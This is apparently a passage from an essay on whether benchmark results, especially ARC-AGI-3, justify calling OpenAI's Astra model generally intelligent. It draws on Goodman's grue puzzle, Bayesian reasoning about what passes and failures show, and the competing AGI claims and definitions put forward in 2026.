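The relations between abilities can also change as models change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of four benchmarks, in which a single component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second component, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a pattern found in older models holds for Astra.

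Researchers can build a sound chain if each study tests the cases that the previous one reached. The conclusion then extends only as far as the tested links. A law firm doesn't need a chain if it tests the intended use directly, but general intelligence can't be tested this way because nobody can sample everything it covers.

### Green, grue and general

Choosing how far to extend a result is an old problem in philosophy. Nelson Goodman illustrated it in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". Suppose an object is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is.

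Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why the evidence supports predicting green ones instead, since examining more emeralds before 2030 would never distinguish between the two predictions.

Reynolds applies the puzzle to benchmarks. Here are three descriptions of Astra:

- It can learn any skill a person can learn.
- It can learn any environment that has fixed rules and a definite goal.
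- It can learn turn-based puzzles on a small grid.

All three explanations fit Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The first two also predict that Astra would succeed in a simulated laboratory with fixed rules, while the third leaves this in doubt. Only the first predicts that it would succeed in a business negotiation. Testing Astra on another 1,000 grid games would not help to choose between the explanations.

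Goodman's own answer was that we trust "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. That does little to help someone who wants to call a machine generally intelligent on the basis of one test, because people have made that prediction before, about chess programs for example, and were wrong. The narrower descriptions are also much more plausible than "grue", since "very good at chess and nothing else" accurately described Deep Blue. A defender of Astra can reply that the comparison with Deep Blue is unfair because Astra writes software and does mathematics as well as playing games. This is a good reply, but it relies on evidence from outside the benchmark.

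Reynolds doesn't treat past success as the only guide. The practical advice is to state exactly how far one is extending the result, then test a case where the rival descriptions predict different outcomes. For Astra, that could be a task that involves chance or one whose goal changes partway through.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

A pass on a test can be much stronger or weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is generally intelligent, and that 95% of generally intelligent systems would pass the test. How much a pass should raise the 20% estimate then depends on how often systems without general intelligence also pass.

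Imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 200 are general, and 190 of those pass the test. If 5% of the other 800 pass, that adds 40 passes, so 190 of the 230 systems that pass are general. If 50% of the other 800 pass, that adds 400, and only 190 of 590 are general.

| Share of non-general systems that pass | Probability of generality after a pass | Probability of generality after a failure |
|---|---|---|
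| 5% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.4% |

In the first row, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 19 and a failure divides them by 19, so the two results are equally strong evidence. In the second row, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.9, while a failure divides them by 10. Failing is stronger evidence than passing there only because so many non-general systems can pass.

People at ARC Prize were treating ARC-AGI-3 like the test in the second row well before Astra. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the game developer Lukas Donkers said that a system could master the benchmark without being AGI, but that people could be very confident AGI did not exist as long as nobody had solved it. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called the second point a "falsifiable claim".

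This confidence depends on the assumption that a general system would almost certainly pass. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on ARC-AGI-3. If "general" means as capable as an ordinary person, many general systems would fall well short of a near-perfect score. If only half of them would pass, along with 5% of non-general systems, a failure would lower the probability that a system is general from 20% to about 12%, not to 1%. A harness that discards a model's reasoning could also make a general system fail. The low scores of early 2026 were therefore weaker evidence against AGI than Donkers suggested.

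The other figure, the share of non-general systems that pass, is harder to estimate because researchers disagree about which systems are general. Cognizant's tiny puzzle-solver gives some idea of this share for ARC-AGI-1, because it got about 76% of the public evaluation tasks right and nobody claims it is general. A tester could look for a similarly specialized system that does well on ARC-AGI-3. If a small model trained only on games could pass, a high score would be much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

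### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than many headlines implied. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now". But he also called AGI a "blurry thing" and said most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He went further with reporters, saying "I think we're there" but leaving others to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

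Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but didn't mention this standard in September. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's Astra can meet it. Huang also has a financial interest in the claim because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. He may still be right, but his statement can't be checked without a definition or a test.

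Gary Marcus made the same objection, complaining that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus then applied a standard of his own, a list of ten tasks, and said that Astra met only one or two. The tasks come from a bet that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made at the end of 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They include:

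- following a new film and knowing when to laugh
- mastering a new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery

Completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but failing to do so would be only weak evidence against it, because most people would fail too. Very few adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, for example, although Roytburg presents the list as things a well-educated adult can do. Suppose 10% of systems with ordinary human generality would complete eight tasks, compared with 1% of other systems. If the initial probability that a system is general is 20%, a pass would raise it to 71%, while a failure would lower it only to 18.5%. ARC Prize expects the reverse from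 its own benchmark, with a failure being more informative than a pass.

Marcus's list is therefore a fair answer to Huang, who offered no standard, but a low score on it doesn't show that Astra is less general than an ordinary person. The score is also Marcus's own judgement, and he is a party to the bet.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) takes a broader approach and compares Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It concludes that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities. (It also credits Brockman's "we're there" remark to the Stratechery interview, which doesn't contain it.)

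The comparison is most useful for distinguishing which system did what. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model produced the proof, and OpenAI says it used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with the other model's work, but for Turing's imitation game its own table lists "prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. Astra would very probably do well at the game, but by Reynolds's standard, one model's result doesn't count as another's just because they share a brand name.

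ARC Prize, which had the most direct evidence, made the most limited claim. It called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

### The same result under each definition

The argument over Astra is partly about evidence and partly about definitions. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, where it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This table applies each definition to those results.

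| Definition of general intelligence | What the result supports | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across all computable environments | High reward in 55 small environments with fixed rules | Results from a much wider sample, including environments that involve chance, and an agreed way to weight them |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Fast learning of new games, measured in actions | How much Astra had practised on similar games, and results in a format its developers did not expect |
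| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Human-level efficiency on one family of skills | The same comparison for other skills, especially open-ended ones |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Better than typical successful players at one kind of task | Results from skilled adults across a broad list of mental tasks |
| Economically valuable work | Very little directly | Comparisons with workers in many occupations, with little supervision |
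| Human ability profile | A high score on parts of one ability out of ten, on-the-spot reasoning | Scores for the other nine, especially long-term memory |

The result is most relevant to skill-acquisition efficiency and to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, because Chollet designed the series around them. Even for these, the missing information about practice is a serious problem, because practice counts as experience.

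Other benchmarks are more relevant to the economic definition. Business Standard lists Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on multi-step workflows. These scores are better evidence about work than any game result, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most work. Showing that would require workers' results on the same tasks and a set of tasks that represents work across the whole economy.

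The economist Basil Halperin suggests an indirect check. If investors expect AI to speed up growth greatly, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth they expect. Roytburg reports that these rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that Astra's release made little difference. This check measures investors' beliefs, which can be wrong, but no AI company or benchmark maker controls the result.

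### Whether replacing the test moves the goalposts

Critics can fairly ask what result would satisfy ARC Prize. It has replaced its benchmark each time machines got close to mastering it, and it was already considering the next version when it published Astra's scores. If a pass always leads to a new test, the critics say, no pass can confirm anything. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly accuses Marcus of shifting the debate from a definition of AGI he helped write to the tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

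The charge against Marcus is only partly right. The bet predates Astra by about ten months, so he didn't invent harder tasks after seeing it. But he had two published standards to choose from and chose the one an ordinary person would fail.

ARC Prize defends its series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. On this view, passing one version still shows a certain level of ability after a harder version is released, just as a high jumper's cleared height still counts after the bar is raised. This defence is honest, and ARC Prize said before the test that a pass would not prove that a system was AGI.

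Its public message was not always so clear. In April 2026 Semafor reported that the foundation had presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn people when true AGI arrived. According to the same report, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The top score on the standard test then rose from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months, and ARC Prize acknowledged progress. That is consistent with Chollet's statement, but a reader who had heard only about the warning could reasonably feel misled.

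If failing a test would lower the probability that a system is general, passing it has to raise that probability. This is because the probability before the test must equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. In the second row of the table, 59% of systems pass and 41% fail, and the probability of generality is 32% after a pass and 2.4% after a failure. The weighted average, 0.59 × 32% + 0.41 × 2.4%, is about 20%, which was the probability before the test. Kamradt of ARC Prize therefore could not claim that failing ARC-AGI-3 was evidence against AGI and also hold that passing it is no evidence of AGI.

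Moving the goalposts, in these terms, means assuming before a test that very few non-general systems could pass, then deciding after a system passes that many could, so the pass loses most of its value as evidence. Donkers came close to the first assumption in spring 2026, when he predicted that only a system built on a completely new approach would master the benchmark. He described this as his personal view, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Astra's design to check the prediction. But anyone who shared his view should either accept Astra's score as strong evidence or give a reason for changing their mind. A good reason would be new evidence, such as a specialised model that also passes, rather than discomfort with the conclusion.

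It is harder to know when ARC Prize would stop. Kamradt told Push to Talk that an AI able to do anything a human can would basically be AGI. Chollet had proposed a similar rule in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule is less objective than it sounds, because the result depends on how hard people search for such tasks. Suppose a system can handle 99% of the kinds of task that people find easy. A designer who tries 300 kinds has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the system fails, so the gap between people and AI would still appear open when it had almost closed.

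A criterion fixed in advance would answer the charge if it sampled tasks instead of searching for failures. It could work as follows:

1. An independent group designs 100 different kinds of task that ordinary people can learn quickly, and keeps them sealed. These have to differ in format, so 100 grid games would count as one kind.
2. The group publishes the pass mark, the harness, the budget and the exact claim that a pass would support. ARC Prize, the AI company and any critics who want to take part say in advance whether they accept them.
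3. After the company has finished training the model, the group draws five kinds at random. The model has to match the median person on all five.
4. If the model passes, the people who signed accept the claim. They can set harder tests afterwards, but only for different claims.

A general system that could handle 99 of the 100 kinds would pass 95% of the time. A system that could handle only half of them would pass about 3% of the time. If the probability that a system is general started at 20%, a pass would raise it to about 89%, and a failure would lower it to about 1%.

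The main obstacle is cost. ARC Prize hired 11 game developers to make 135 games in a single format, and 100 formats would take far more work. A smaller pool would be cheaper but would give a less reliable answer. Someone would also have to decide which kinds of task belong in the pool, so the criterion would still depend on a definition, though nobody could change it after seeing the score.

### Whether the evidence is already strong enough

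Some researchers think this much caution is a mistake. In *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI systems already had human-level general intelligence. They took general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth across mental abilities. It didn't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has. Language models could already hold convincing conversations, solve very hard mathematical problems and help with research in many subjects. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and Chen and his colleagues saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

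This argument relies on what Reynolds calls convergence, where separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, rather than on a chain of reasoning that starts from one benchmark. That makes it much harder to dismiss than Huang's post. Astra's success at unfamiliar games has strengthened the argument by weakening one of the best counterexamples.

Its strength depends on how independent the pieces are. A single pass on the weaker test from earlier, which half of all non-general systems pass, raises the probability of generality from 20% to 32%. Passing five such tests would raise it to 86% if the tests were independent. But if every system that passes one of them also passes the other four, perhaps because it trained on similar material for all of them, the probability stays at 32%. Language models probably fall somewhere in between. A model's skill at law and its skill at chemistry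 may both come from reading a large part of the internet, but that explanation works less well for games whose rules nobody had published.

A high score is also a less reliable guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be astonishing in a healthy adult.

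Chollet's followers would add that the argument is based on the skills models have and leaves out how much training they needed. A defender can answer that how much training an ability took doesn't change whether someone has it, just as a fluent speaker is no less fluent for having taken ten years to learn. That is true of fluency, but a person with general intelligence can also pick up a new skill, so the answer works only if the model can too.

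The two sides could agree on a test of that. A company would put Astra, or its successor, into an unfamiliar job for a month alongside new hires, with the same instructions and the same access to colleagues, and compare how much each had improved by the end. If Chen and his colleagues are right, the model should do at least respectably, including on parts of the job that appear in no benchmark. If it kept repeating mistakes that the new hires had stopped making in the first week, its high scores across many benchmarks would be much weaker evidence of general intelligence.
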